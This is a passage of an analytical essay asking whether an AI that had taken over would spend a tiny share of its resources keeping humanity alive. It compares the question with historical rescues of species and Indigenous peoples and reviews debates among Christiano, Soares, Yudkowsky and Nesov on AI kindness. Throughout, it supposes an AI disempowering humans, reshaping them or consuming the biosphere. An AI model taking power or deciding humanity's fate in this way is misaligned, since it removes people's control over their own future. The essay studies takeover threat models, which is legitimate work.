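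Some settlers killed for gain, shooting people to secure grazing land. But Aboriginal attacks killed around 200 colonists, and by the end fear and revenge drove much of the violence. In 1830 Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur sent more than 2,000 men across the settled districts in a long line, hoping to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula. The operation, known as the Black Line, cost about £30,000, an enormous sum for a small colony, and captured two people. Out of fear, the government spent far more on trying to catch a few hundred people than anyone later proposed to spend on keeping them alive.

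George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher whom Arthur employed, had more success by persuasion. Between 1830 and 1834 he induced most of the survivors to move to islands in Bass Strait. According to the Aboriginal Land Council of Tasmania, the first settlement on Flinders Island had no fresh water and tended to flood, and several people died there. In 1833 the authorities opened another settlement, Wybalenna, on the same island.

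Most of the people sent to Wybalenna died, many of them from influenza, pneumonia and tuberculosis. The toll depends on whom one counts. The National Museum of Australia's *Residence of the Aborigines, Flinders Island, by John Skinner Prout, 1846* gives 134 people exiled in the early 1830s and 47 remaining in 1847, a fall of 87. The Land Council estimates that about 300 people passed through the settlement. On that count the deaths could exceed 200, though some people left and others were born there.

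In 1846 eight men at Wybalenna petitioned Queen Victoria about their treatment. They said they were not prisoners and had given up their country freely after defending it. The petition led to an inquiry, and in 1847 the government closed the settlement and moved the 47 survivors to Oyster Cove, a former convict station on the Tasmanian mainland that it had abandoned as unhealthy. By the late 1850s fewer than twenty of them were alive.

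It is less clear whether the people at Wybalenna could have been saved cheaply than it is for the Mandan. Doctors of the 1830s could not cure pneumonia or tuberculosis, and these diseases killed newly exposed peoples in many places. The government could have provided dry housing, clean water and better food for a few hundred people at a small fraction of what the Black Line cost, but officials neglected to do so. It could also have let them go home, which was probably what they most needed. That would have taken little money, but it would have meant giving back some of the land the colonists had fought for and resisting pressure from frightened settlers. Historians still debate whether these events, taken together, were genocide.

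Aboriginal Tasmanians survived with almost no help from official protection. According to Wikipedia's *Aboriginal Tasmanians*, colonial writers wrongly called Truganini (died 1876) and Fanny Cochrane Smith (died 1905) the last of their people. Smith had eleven children, and other communities descend from Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Wybalenna is now Aboriginal land.

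The belief that Aboriginal Tasmanians were dying out led collectors to compete for their bones. Truganini had asked for a burial that would keep her body from them, but the museum in Hobart obtained her skeleton and displayed it from 1904 to 1947. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who takes comfort in the idea that an AI would at least keep a record of humanity, because the colony took more care to preserve her remains than to preserve her community.

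The Beothuk of Newfoundland were fewer to begin with, perhaps 500 to 1,000 people when Europeans arrived. English settlers occupied the coasts and salmon rivers they depended on, some settlers killed them, and tuberculosis spread among those who retreated inland. From 1769 governors issued proclamations against the killing but seldom enforced them. In the 1780s George Cartwright, a trader, proposed a reserve where the Beothuk could live undisturbed, but the government did not create one. Officials instead offered rewards to anyone who could bring in a Beothuk as a go-between. These rewards led a party of settlers to seize a woman named Demasduit in 1819 and kill her husband. Shanawdithit, the last Beothuk known to the colonists, died of tuberculosis in 1829. Mi'kmaq tradition holds that some Beothuk joined other peoples and left descendants.

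A reserve for the Beothuk would have cost little public money, but fishermen wanted the same coast. It also might not have worked, since only a few hundred Beothuk may have been left by then. Officials had some goodwill towards them for sixty years, but acted on it mainly by trying to make contact, when keeping settlers away would have helped more.

### Peoples a state can protect by staying away

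About 200 groups today avoid regular contact with outsiders. Their situation is the closest today to the one humanity would face after an AI takeover. They are weak, have little to trade, and live in places that a more powerful society could use, but a government can protect them largely by leaving them alone.

The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel, an island in the Indian Ocean that belongs to India. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took six of them to Port Blair. All six quickly fell ill, two adults died, and he sent the children back with presents. Contact was far worse for the Great Andamanese on nearby islands, whose population fell from several thousand to a few dozen. Indian officials took gifts to North Sentinel for some decades but stopped in the 1990s. Since then the government has banned anyone from approaching the island and has watched it from a distance. When the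 islanders killed an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018, the authorities did not prosecute them or recover his body. In 2025 police arrested another American after he landed there.

The policy requires some patrols and leaving about 60 square kilometres alone, or one part in 55,000 of India's land. That share is some 18,000 times the billionth that Greenblatt gave as an upper estimate for preserving a living Earth. India does this for perhaps 50 to 200 people who shoot arrows at visitors, which makes the policy one of the best illustrations of Christiano's argument.

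However, North Sentinel has no harbour or mine that anyone badly wants. Roughly 300 Shompen live on Great Nicobar, another Indian island, and most of them also avoid outsiders. The government has approved a container port, an airport and a new city there. Under the same laws, the same government is more willing to put an isolated people at risk where the land has a valuable use.

Since 1987, Brazil has had a policy of not seeking contact with isolated peoples. In the most extreme case, it protected one man. Ranchers and their gunmen had killed the rest of his people in the state of Rondônia from the 1970s to the 1990s to take the forest. Officials found him living alone in 1996. He refused every approach, and they knew him only as the "man of the hole", after the pits he dug. The government closed the Tanaru territory, about 8,000 hectares, to outsiders, and its staff monitored him and sometimes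 left tools and seeds. In August 2022 they found him dead in his hammock, apparently of natural causes.

The territory was about one part in 100,000 of Brazil. It was worth very little to the country as a whole, but enough to the ranchers that they killed for it. The state had the means to protect the people who lived there, but it had no officials on the ground to stop the gunmen. It later paid to protect the survivor, when it was too late to save the group.

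Survival International, a London-based campaign group, published the fullest recent count of uncontacted peoples in October 2025. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) lists 188 groups in South America, six in Asia and two in the Pacific, with 124 of them in Brazil. Such counts are uncertain because researchers rely on abandoned camps, aerial photographs and reports from neighbours. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, has listed 114 records of isolated groups and confirmed only about 28 of them. This matters because governments often protect land only after they have confirmed that somebody lives there.

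Survival warned that almost half the groups could disappear within ten years unless governments and companies act. This is a campaigner's warning rather than a forecast, and Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay that he could not endorse one of the report's claims. The threats are well documented. CBS News' *Half of uncontacted Indigenous tribes "could be wiped out" in 10 years* reports that logging threatens nearly 65 per cent of the groups, mining about 40 per cent and agribusiness about 20 per cent, so some groups face several threats at once. Roads, dams and railways threaten at least 35 groups in South America, according to the Latin America Bureau's *Survival International report*. The same piece describes how influenza and measles almost wiped out the Nambikwara of Brazil after the government built a highway through their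 territory.

Most of these threats come from killing for gain or from indifference to what a profitable project will do. The Nambikwara were in the way of a road, and its builders did not set out to harm them. Popular Science's *Half of all uncontacted Indigenous tribes may disappear by 2036* quotes Survival as saying that where outsiders respect the rights of uncontacted peoples, "they thrive and survive". These peoples need almost no services from the state, but they do need it to give up the timber and minerals on their land and to make everyone else give them up too. An AI could be in the same position with regard to Earth, since feeding people would take very little but holding back its own industry, or a rival's, would take more.

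### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Powerful societies have sometimes done far more for weaker peoples than any of these cases required. The most expensive known example is Britain's effort to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced more than half the world's sugar. Parliament nevertheless banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in British colonies. Until 1867 Britain also bribed and coerced other countries into stopping the trade, and kept warships off West Africa to catch slavers.

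*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, about 5,000 Britons died, mostly of disease, and that the campaign cost 1.78 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of their output in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996.

| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Per cent of national income a year |
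|---|---|
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Total as published | 1.78 |

The rows add up to 1.95. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape probably counted those exports as part of the supplies to slave traders.

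The historian Alan Lester objects to how British commentators have used the total. Some have claimed that the navy's West Africa Squadron consumed 2 per cent of the country's output, but the squadron comes under the smallest item in the table. Most of the rest is money Britons would have earned by continuing to trade and exploit slaves. The £20 million in compensation went to the slave owners and none to the people they had enslaved.

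Lester also takes issue with Biggar's *How a narrative of black victimhood and white guilt* (2024), which cites the economic historian David Eltis for the claim that Britain spent almost as much on suppressing the slave trade between 1816 and 1862 as it had made from the trade over an equal period before 1807. Eltis made this claim only in absolute terms, a qualification Biggar left out. The earlier profits were larger as a share of national income, and Britons had profited from the trade for some 200 years.

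These are good objections to treating the campaign as a gift, since few would call it generous to give up income from robbing people. But lost income is the right measure of what a powerful agent will give up, because an AI that spared humanity would mostly be forgoing gains, such as the galaxies it would lose through delay. A separate problem is that the estimate depends on guesses about how much trade Britain would have done over sixty years if it had never abolished slavery. The naval and diplomatic costs are more certain. Eltis put spending on suppression at £250,000 a year or more. This is in line with 0.05 per cent of national income in the middle of the period, which is still half a million times as large a share as a billionth.

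Scholars also disagree about how much good the campaign did. The navy seized about 1,600 ships carrying some 150,000 people, but slavers still shipped around 525,000 people across the Atlantic in an average decade between 1811 and 1850. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts, including diplomatic and military pressure, with ending about 80 per cent of the trade. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarises a new study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, calls the patrols only modestly successful and attributes the big change to Brazil's ban on the trade in 1850. Brazil had passed a similar law in 1831, but the trade had boomed regardless. In 1850, British warships attacked slavers in Brazilian harbours before the ban. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) argues that force worked that year largely because the Brazilian state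 had grown stronger and its leaders had come to see their interests differently.

The people whom the navy "freed" did not get to go home. According to Lester, British officials conscripted at least 8,000 of them into the military and bound others to unpaid work for up to fourteen years. The navy landed about 24,000 people at St Helena, where some 6,000 died, and the authorities shipped most of the survivors to the Caribbean or the Cape. Britain needed labour and had the power to decide what happened to the people it rescued.

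The question most relevant to AI is why Britain kept up the patrols. Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on whether to withdraw them and found that moral conviction explained support for the patrols better than economic interest did. Kaufmann and Pape agree that the conviction was real, but they think it had less to do with concern for Africans than one might suppose. The antislavery movement's core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. They saw slavery as one part of a corrupt order for which God would punish England, and they wanted to purify their own country.

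Conviction alone would not have won over Parliament. Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate after the reform of 1832, and elections were close, so both parties had reason to satisfy them. Politicians gained votes only because voters cared about slavery enough to bear the policy's costs, so Lester oversimplifies in reading the electoral incentive as proof that the policy was self-interested. A minority's moral concern determined the policy of a state whose leaders mostly felt it less strongly. A minor concern might prevail in the same way in a mind made of competing parts, like the parliament of subagents discussed earlier, but it would not in an AI with a single goal.

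Parliament voted the £20 million in 1833, the year Wybalenna opened, after abolitionists had presented more than 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign in the Commons, later chaired an inquiry into the treatment of Indigenous peoples across the empire, so the exiles on Flinders Island had sympathisers in London, but they had no organised bloc of voters. Their own petition to the Queen had eight names on it.

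## What did successful rescues require, and would an AI require it too?

The exiles on Flinders Island had sympathisers in London, a petition before the Queen and needs that would have taken little money to meet, but most of them still died. Goodwill and a low price are evidently not enough. Comparing similar cases with different outcomes, such as two lizard species on one island or two peoples exposed to the same epidemic, helps show what else a rescue requires.

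### Five conditions

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wanted this particular species or people to survive | Cree | Mandan |
| The wish won attention before it was too late | Blue-tailed skink | Christmas Island forest skink |
| Whoever held the wish had authority to act | Orange-bellied parrot | Christmas Island pipistrelle |
| No stronger interest or fear opposed it | Sentinelese | Shompen |
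| The effort lasted | California condor | Vaquita |

A rescuer can act without affection. The Hudson's Bay Company had a commercial reason to vaccinate the Cree, who trapped furs for it, while the American secretary of war had no such reason to protect the Mandan. But a rescuer does have to want to save the particular group at risk. The Australian government killed yellow crazy ants to protect Christmas Island's wildlife, and 63 per cent of the island is a national park. Woinarski and colleagues doubt that killing the ants helped the pipistrelle or the forest skink, and they judge the park entirely ineffective against whatever was killing the two animals. An AI that cared about life or intelligence in general could let humanity die out in the same way.

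The skinks show how much timing matters. The same department tried to breed both species, but by the time it went looking for forest skinks it could catch only three females. Hardly anyone outside the department knew there was a problem. While the pipistrelle, the forest skink and the Bramble Cay melomys were declining, researchers published no peer-reviewed article devoted to any of them, and most monitoring results stayed in internal reports. Lindy Lumsden and the Australasian Bat Society argued for the pipistrelle, but Woinarski and colleagues found no one who did the same for the melomys.

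Martin and colleagues compared the efforts to save the bat and the parrot using a standard breakdown of how organisations make decisions. Someone has to gather information, recommend a course, turn the recommendation into a plan, start on time and carry the plan out as intended. Both efforts had good information and people urging action, but only the parrot's had a team with the authority to complete the remaining steps.

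The po'ouli, the small Hawaiian bird that died out soon after officials decided to capture the last three, had the same trouble as the bat. According to *Leadership and conservation effectiveness* (Black, Groombridge and Jones, 2011), officials proposed in 1999 to move some of these birds so they might breed. Bureaucratic delays held up the attempt until 2002, and it failed. In 2004 the team caught a male, which died before anyone could find him a mate.

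India protects the Sentinelese, whose island nobody badly wants, better than the Shompen, who live where the government wants to build a port. Fear can also prevent protection, as it did in Tasmania.

Some rescues also have to continue indefinitely. Vaquitas will drown as long as fishermen use gillnets, but Mexico's compensation for fishermen covered only two years. Condors will swallow lead as long as hunters use lead bullets. Bakker et al. (2026) report that after three decades of heavy spending and two legal bans on lead ammunition in California, more condors were dying of lead poisoning than before. They argue that changes in how people and condors behave have hidden the success of these measures. Either way, the birds still depend on people who keep paying to protect them.

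A rescue seems to need all five conditions, even when several measures could each have worked. Woinarski and colleagues investigated the three Australian extinctions the way a coroner investigates deaths, and concluded that correcting any one of the critical failures might have prevented each extinction. These corrections were different routes to survival, such as keeping foreign predators off Christmas Island or breeding the bats in captivity. Each route would still have needed somebody who wanted it, noticed in time and could act. If each of the five conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

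### Did cost decide the outcome?

The sums of money don't fit well with the simpler explanation that people save what is cheap and lose what is expensive. Saving the pipistrelle or vaccinating the Mandan would have taken far less money than saving the condor, yet only the condor was rescued in time. Agencies spent millions of dollars on the po'ouli and still lost it. Black and colleagues say the money went into protecting habitat, with no concerted effort to learn the bird's biology or find out in detail why it was declining.

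All of these rescues were cheap, by the standard of a thousandth of a year's government spending. Even the condor, which had cost $35 million by the mid-2000s, took only about one part in 70,000 of the US government's annual spending at the time. Every one of these governments could easily have paid, so price can hardly explain why some rescues succeeded and others failed. The one expensive case is Britain's campaign against the slave trade, which Kaufmann and Pape estimate took about 1.8 percent of national income, and Britain kept it up for sixty years. That share is about 18 million times the billionth of an AI's resources that a living Earth might take.

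Price does matter somewhat. The committee that advised against catching the pipistrelles asked whether large sums should go to single species, and it might have been more willing to recommend a cheaper rescue. At a lower price, a weaker wish to save the species is enough. Once the price is so low that a government would barely notice it, the other conditions matter more.

Vladimir Nesov gives a better version of the cost explanation in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He argues that now that people care about preservation, the species in danger are the ones costly to preserve "in various ways", and money is only one of these. People also have to realize what they are doing to a species, coordinate to protect it, and put up with any damage it does to them. A technologically mature superintelligence would find all this easy, because it would know what was happening to humanity, its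 parts could coordinate, and humans could no longer hurt it. Keeping them alive would then take very little matter and energy.

Nesov treats farm animals as a separate case, since people keep them alive in huge numbers but treat them badly. He points out that their suffering is a side effect of getting something useful from them. A mature AI would have no use for humans, so it wouldn't have that reason to make them suffer.

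His account explains several of the losses better than money does. The forest skink's decline got almost no public attention, and Mexico has struggled to make fishermen and traffickers obey a ban. His account works less well for the pipistrelle in February 2009. By then a committee had read the reports, met and advised the minister, so the government had already given the decision most of the attention it needed. It still had to judge whether the attempt was worth the money and the risk. His account fits the Mandan case worst. Officials knew the danger and Congress had approved the money, but the secretary of war had no reason to want the Mandan alive.

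The theory could also become circular. If every failed rescue counts as proof that the rescue must have been demanding in some way, no failure could count against the theory. To test it, someone would have to measure the attention and coordination each rescue needed without yet knowing how the case ended.

A reader of Nesov's essay objected that an AI would have to want humanity's survival enough to bring it about, and pointed to extinct species and Indigenous peoples as evidence that people have a bad record of doing so. Nesov agreed that his argument needs an AI with at least a minimal concern for humanity, and that needing few resources "only helps up to a point". Another reader called the outcome Nesov expects, in which humanity survives with almost no resources, a very fragile equilibrium. This reader argued that humans would die out if the AI valued them slightly less, and that it would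 share power with them if it valued them slightly more. But the range is wide when measured by the share of its resources that an AI would use, since the largest share that leads to this outcome is ten million times the smallest. An AI willing to use anything from a billionth to a hundredth of its resources would keep humanity alive and leave it a small part of the universe.

### What hand-picked cases cannot show

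A pair of cases can suggest that a condition mattered, but can't show how often cheap rescues happen. That would require listing every species and people that a powerful society knew was in decline and could have saved cheaply, then counting the survivors. The records are too poor for that. Australian Geographic's *Time to plug holes in species conservation* reports that Australia has officially lost 35 plants, 39 mammals, 22 birds, four frogs, a reptile and a giant earthworm, but that the true number is very likely much higher.

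Conservationists often leave their failures unreported, as Woinarski and colleagues point out, whereas hospitals have long investigated theirs. Early successes also go unrecorded, such as when a warden removes the rats from an island while its birds are still common. These gaps bias the record in opposite directions, and we can't tell which bias is larger. The closest thing to a success rate is the estimate by Bolam and colleagues that, since 1993, conservation has prevented more bird and mammal extinctions than have occurred. But it covers only animals that were already near extinction, and it includes rescues regardless of cost.

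Hindsight is another problem, because anyone who knows that a species died out can usually find a delay or a timid official to blame. Black and colleagues, including Carl Jones, who had led the rescue of the Mauritius kestrel, knew how their cases had ended when they compared the leaders. They traced failure to management in which senior officials decide and field staff obey. Yet their five examples of poor performance include the giant panda and the black-footed ferret, neither of which has died out.

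Martin and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own comparison. People saved the spectacular condor and the colourful parrot, while the two species that died out were small and lived on remote islands. Perhaps good leadership saved the condor and the parrot, or perhaps attractive animals get better leaders. Martin and colleagues think only a systematic study of many cases could separate these explanations.

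The biggest gap in this history is that every powerful party was human. Portman and Poyer, the bat committee and the British Parliament had very different aims, but they all had human emotions and limited time. A condition that held in every successful rescue might therefore be necessary for any agent, or only for people.

### Which conditions reflect human limits?

*Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and 't Hart, 2019) looks for the causes of government inaction in individuals, organisations, governments and networks. Individual officials cope with too much work, for example, and organisations handle information badly. ANZSOG's *Understanding why policymakers 'do nothing'* (2019) lists the kinds of inaction McConnell and 't Hart distinguish as calculated, ideological, imposed, reluctant and inadvertent.

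A superintelligence would avoid inadvertent inaction more easily than any other kind. The port officials at Apia let sick passengers ashore in a single day's lapse, but an AI could watch every port on Earth at once. It would also find out what was wrong more quickly. Biologists first studied the condor closely in the 1930s and took about half a century to identify lead as the main cause of its decline. Humans can also explain what they need, which no bat or porpoise could do, but this helps only if the listener cares. The eight petitioners at Wybalenna could explain what was wrong, but doing so did little to help them.

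Even a very intelligent agent would sometimes delay on purpose, because waiting is sometimes the best choice. The government delayed catching the pipistrelles partly to test its methods on a more common bat. An AI might put off preserving humans until it had better technology, while its factories kept heating the planet. Nesov accepts that an AI would have to form the intention to preserve humanity while there was still something left to preserve. He suggests that an AI in a hurry could scan everyone and bring them back when it was more convenient. But a reader noted that an impatient AI might convert the biosphere into computers before it had invented uploading.

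This weakens Nesov's case more than he acknowledges. His argument describes technologically mature AIs, but the decision about humanity would probably come early, when the AI had fewer machines and perhaps some rivals. He himself places much of the remaining danger in the period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. An AI at that stage could have some of the shortages that made human rescues fail.

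Authority would be less of an obstacle for an AI that had taken over, because it would need no minister's approval to act. Fear of being blamed for a failed rescue often makes officials prefer to do nothing, but the AI would have no voters to blame it. A large AI might still divide its work among billions of copies, and the copies watching over humans might not control the factories. Unlike Lumsden, though, those copies could pass on everything they knew to whichever copy made the decision.

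Whether anyone would oppose the rescue depends on how many AIs there were. A single AI would have no fishermen to compensate, although its own other goals could compete for the same resources. Several AIs would have to restrain one another. Beneath Nesov's essay, one commenter expected greedy AIs to outgrow the rest. Another replied that the head of a trillion-dollar company is usually less ruthless than a warlord, so ruthlessness doesn't always win. Someone answered that company heads live under laws and states, and that humans would have much better chances if AIs formed a "decent society" of their own. AIs might solve this coordination problem better than Mexico has, since they could perhaps inspect each other's workings and enforce agreements automatically.

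An AI could probably keep up an effort for longer than any government. People retire, elections change budgets, and public interest moves on. Nesov argues that if AIs are competent enough to stop their own values from drifting, even a minimal concern for humanity would last indefinitely. But for that concern to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, the risk that the AI abandons humanity in any one year would have to be below about one in 10 billion.

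An AI that prevented its values from drifting would also preserve any indifference to humans. It would never change its mind as some powerful societies have after treating people badly. In 1880 a British officer carried off six Sentinelese, and a little over a century later the Indian government was keeping visitors away from their island. Britain went from being a leading slave trader to hunting slave ships within a few decades.

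An AI would also have to want a rescue, as people did. Greater intelligence would help it carry one out, but would not make it want to.

### Does it help to know the victims?

Many rescues began only when a handful of individuals were left, some with names, like Old Blue, the last productive female black robin. A possible explanation comes from some well-known psychology experiments in which people gave more to help one identified child than to help many people described by statistics. If people generally respond this way, a species may have to become nearly extinct before it seems real to donors. An AI trained on human writing might also learn this tendency, and it would know every living person as an individual.

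The evidence for this effect has become much weaker. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that Maier and others repeated one of the classic experiments in 2024 and found no support for the effect. In July 2026 René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam reviewed which findings about charitable giving hold up when other researchers test them. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports that the effect failed in field experiments and in a study that a journal had accepted before anyone knew the results. If people hardly have this bias, an AI is unlikely to inherit much of it from them.

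Other findings did hold up, namely that people give more when someone asks them directly and when their gift is likely to push a campaign past its target. These findings fit the cases better, since Lumsden, Hornaday and Buxton all kept asking. They also suggest a less sentimental reason why help arrives late, which is that campaigners have a clear and urgent goal once only a few animals are left.

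### One willing person among many

Many rescues happened because one person cared far more than the rest. Nearly everyone else alive at the time did nothing for the bison or the Mauritius kestrel. President Grant did not sign the bill to protect the bison, but ranchers could still raise bison calves. Norman Myers thought the money for the kestrel might do more good elsewhere, but Carl Jones kept working to save it.

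Suppose that each person with the means to carry out a rescue has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wanting to. If there are *n* such people and they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If one person in a thousand would carry out a rescue, the chance of finding at least one such person is 63 per cent among a thousand people and over 99 per cent among 5,000. So a society can have an excellent record of rescues even if almost none of its members would carry one out. With a single dominant AI, humanity would depend on the choice of one agent. To predict that choice, we should estimate how often a powerful person picked at random would have bothered to carry out a rescue. That figure is much less encouraging than the number of species that people have saved.

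This is probably too gloomy in one respect. Most people did nothing for the kestrel partly because they assumed, correctly, that saving birds was somebody else's job. An AI with all the power would know that if it didn't save humanity, nobody would, so it couldn't leave the work to others even if it only slightly wanted humans to survive.

Involving many people can also hurt a rescue, because some of them can block it. Woinarski and colleagues found it disquieting that single officials may have helped to doom both the melomys and the forest skink, and write that a species' fate "should not hang so capriciously on the foibles of individuals". A private enthusiast could raise bison on a ranch, but could not take the last pipistrelles from a national park without permission. One government controlled everything that happened to those bats, so they are a closer parallel to humanity under a single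 AI than the bison are. No one could stop a dominant AI from saving people, or step in if it chose not to.

Having several AIs with different goals might restore some of the second chances. Suppose only one AI in a thousand cares about humans, and it controls a thousandth of all resources. If preserving a living Earth takes a billionth of the total, this AI could do it with a millionth of its own share. It would still need the others to leave Earth alone, so it might have to compensate them for the delay, much as Mexico tried to compensate its fishermen. The AIs would also have to be truly different from each other, because copies of an indifferent AI would probably be indifferent too.

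### Would an AI preserve people as they are?

An AI could meet all five conditions and still do something terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page of the online supplement to their book. Their main argument is that an AI would have strange desires of its own and probably no drive to conserve humans as humans conserve nature. But they also argue that people would have reason to worry even if it did have that drive.

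They observe that human conservation is selective. People campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out in obscurity, and many would be glad to see the end of the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The frog is a poor example because it was neither obscure nor easy to save. Its two species were famous among biologists because the mothers raised their young in their stomachs. Both vanished in the 1980s, probably from a fungal disease that nobody identified until 1998, and no one had a remedy. The general claim is still sound, and the studies of conservation spending described earlier are far better evidence for it than a few examples.

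Yudkowsky and Soares then consider what people would do with unpleasant species if they had the technology to change them. Screwworm flies lay their eggs on living animals, and the larvae eat the host's flesh, causing extreme pain. Many people would alter the flies to numb their victims or to lay their eggs in plants. An AI with a similar mixture of motives might find some human states of mind just as repellent. It could preserve the species but breed humans to have no loneliness, or no music.

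Human history gives this argument some support. Several of the ranchers who saved the bison crossed them with cattle, and many herds still carry cattle genes. At Wybalenna, Robinson gave the exiles European names and tried to turn them into Christian farmers. People who rescue others, or believe they are, often also want to improve them. But conservationists went to court to keep the last condors wild, and India now leaves the Sentinelese to live as they choose. Both rest on respect for how others already live, which is a different motive from wanting them to exist.

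Nesov thinks an AI could have this respect. He thinks a superintelligence can aim not to coerce weaker minds, and can let things keep some autonomy because they were there first rather than because they are the best possible use of matter. He also argues that an AI that has decided to keep humanity and has set aside resources for it has no reason to give people a worse life than those resources allow, since making them miserable would save no resources.

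That is a good argument against being cruel to save resources, but it doesn't cover an AI that wants people to be different. Such an AI would gain something by altering them, and this would also take only a small share of its resources. If a slight preference is enough to make an AI keep humans alive, a slight preference about what they should be like could be enough to make it change them.

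## Would a powerful AI care about humans at least slightly?

Preserving a living Earth might take a billionth of a powerful AI's resources, so an AI that cared about humans very little, but in a suitable way, could still do it. Christiano thinks an AI may well care that much. He defended this view in a long exchange of comments with Soares and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Much of the later debate has covered the same points.

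### Christiano's case

Christiano calls an agent kind if it gives some weight to what existing weaker agents want. For example, a kind person would try to work out what actual cows want, while someone who only liked the look of cows might replace them with prettier cow-shaped objects. He measures kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend on what weaker agents want. He argues only for tiny amounts of kindness, enough for a trivial effort but not a large sacrifice, and he sets aside AIs that hate humans or have some other strong reason to get rid of them.

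He began with people, who he thinks would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the wishes of weaker agents. He added that people kill cows for a meaningful gain. He gave no figures to support his estimate. In 2012, donors spent one to two millionths of world output on threatened birds, but they were protecting species, not the wishes of individual birds. India's policy towards the Sentinelese fits his definition better, because it sets aside one part in 55,000 of the country's land for people who plainly want visitors to stay away. But the Sentinelese are human, which may make them easier to care about.

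It seemed to Christiano that Soares and Yudkowsky saw a 90 per cent chance that an AI would have less than a trillionth of kindness. He estimated that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, have at least a million times that much. He found it striking that anyone could be so confident that AIs would be so different.

He also argued that a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances to include a kind one. If a mind had 300 independent preferences and each had a 1 per cent chance of being kind, the chance that at least one was kind would be 95 per cent. If a single cause determined all 300, the chance would be only 1 per cent. Nobody knows how independent an AI's preferences would be, and a kind preference would also need enough influence to direct a trillionth of the AI's resources.

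Christiano also argues that a trillionth is so little kindness that neither evolution nor training would put much pressure on a mind to lose it. Developers also train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the AIs for seeming kind to humans. Humans became somewhat kind without any deliberate effort to make them so, and Christiano therefore does not think developers need to solve alignment to get a little kindness from AIs.

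Some readers thought Christiano overstated human kindness. One pointed out that people spend far more on farming animals than on protecting them. Christiano's remark about cows partly answers this, since farmers get meat and milk from the animals, while an AI would get almost nothing from killing humans. Another reader objected that human kindness varies from St Francis to Hitler and can fall to zero for anyone outside the group a person identifies with. This objection is harder to answer, because an AI could inherit human kindness in full and still not count humans as part of its group.

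### Is human kindness an accident?

Yudkowsky believes people became kind through a series of accidents that AI training won't repeat. In his account, early humans had to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship. They mostly lived among allies, so general goodwill served them well. They predicted what others would do by imagining themselves in the same position, and later they acquired religious beliefs that they should be good. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky thought aliens had perhaps a 5 per cent chance of turning out kind and AIs almost none.

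*Human Values Are Contingent*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains how imagining other people's experience can produce empathy. People often wince when they see somebody drop a rock on a toe, because the brain predicts others by simulating their experience on its own machinery, and the observer feels some of what is simulated. Natural selection could use this shortcut because human brains resemble one another. An AI starts without a humanlike brain or body, so its training has to build a model of people from scratch. The page compares expecting AIs to be kind to expecting robot arms to contain blood after seeing only human arms. Soares had argued earlier, in *Niceness is unnatural*, that there are many ways to get the benefits kindness gave our ancestors without being kind.

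Yudkowsky and Soares add that culture mattered. They doubt that slavery would have ended when it did without the Christian belief that God made all people and that their souls are equal. Kaufmann and Pape's history of the British campaign against slavery suggests that abolition came about even less directly, since many of the Dissenters who drove the campaign were trying to purify their own country.

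Christiano did not dispute that these things contributed, but he objected that nobody had shown them to be unusually favourable to kindness. He argued that other intelligent species would have their own accidents, some of which would also encourage kindness. He also thought a long list of causes made humans less likely to be exceptionally kind, because extreme results are rarer when many separate causes add up.

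The argument depends on whether the causes add up. Suppose there are ten independent causes of kindness, and a mind has an even chance of having each one. If each cause contributes some kindness, most minds will have a moderate amount and hardly any will have none. But if kindness requires all ten, only one mind in 1,024 will have it. Christiano's additive reading seems more natural for the items on Yudkowsky's list, since a species without religion could still feel empathy. But some items may depend on others. For instance, religious teaching about strangers might have had little effect on people who felt no empathy.

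Yudkowsky's side also objects that humans naturally treat their own peculiarities as normal. Humans may be asking whether AIs will be kind because kindness is a trait they happen to have and value, like someone who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Christiano replied that every species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will be kind to it, so humans did not pick the question because they happen to be kind. Soares summarised the resulting argument as putting the chance of kindness at about 50 per cent at first, because the one intelligent species we know of is kind, then perhaps lowering it to 10 per cent because human history was odd, but not to 0.1 per cent.

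Christiano saw one compelling argument that a powerful AI might not care about humans. Evolution shaped human motives when our ancestors were not very intelligent, and human intelligence then grew too quickly for evolution to revise those motives. Developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, so they could remove kindness that evolution would have left in place. Christiano thought this would happen only if kindness made an AI do worse in training, but he agreed that an AI would lose its kindness if it were trained long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability.

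### Does imitating people make an AI kind?

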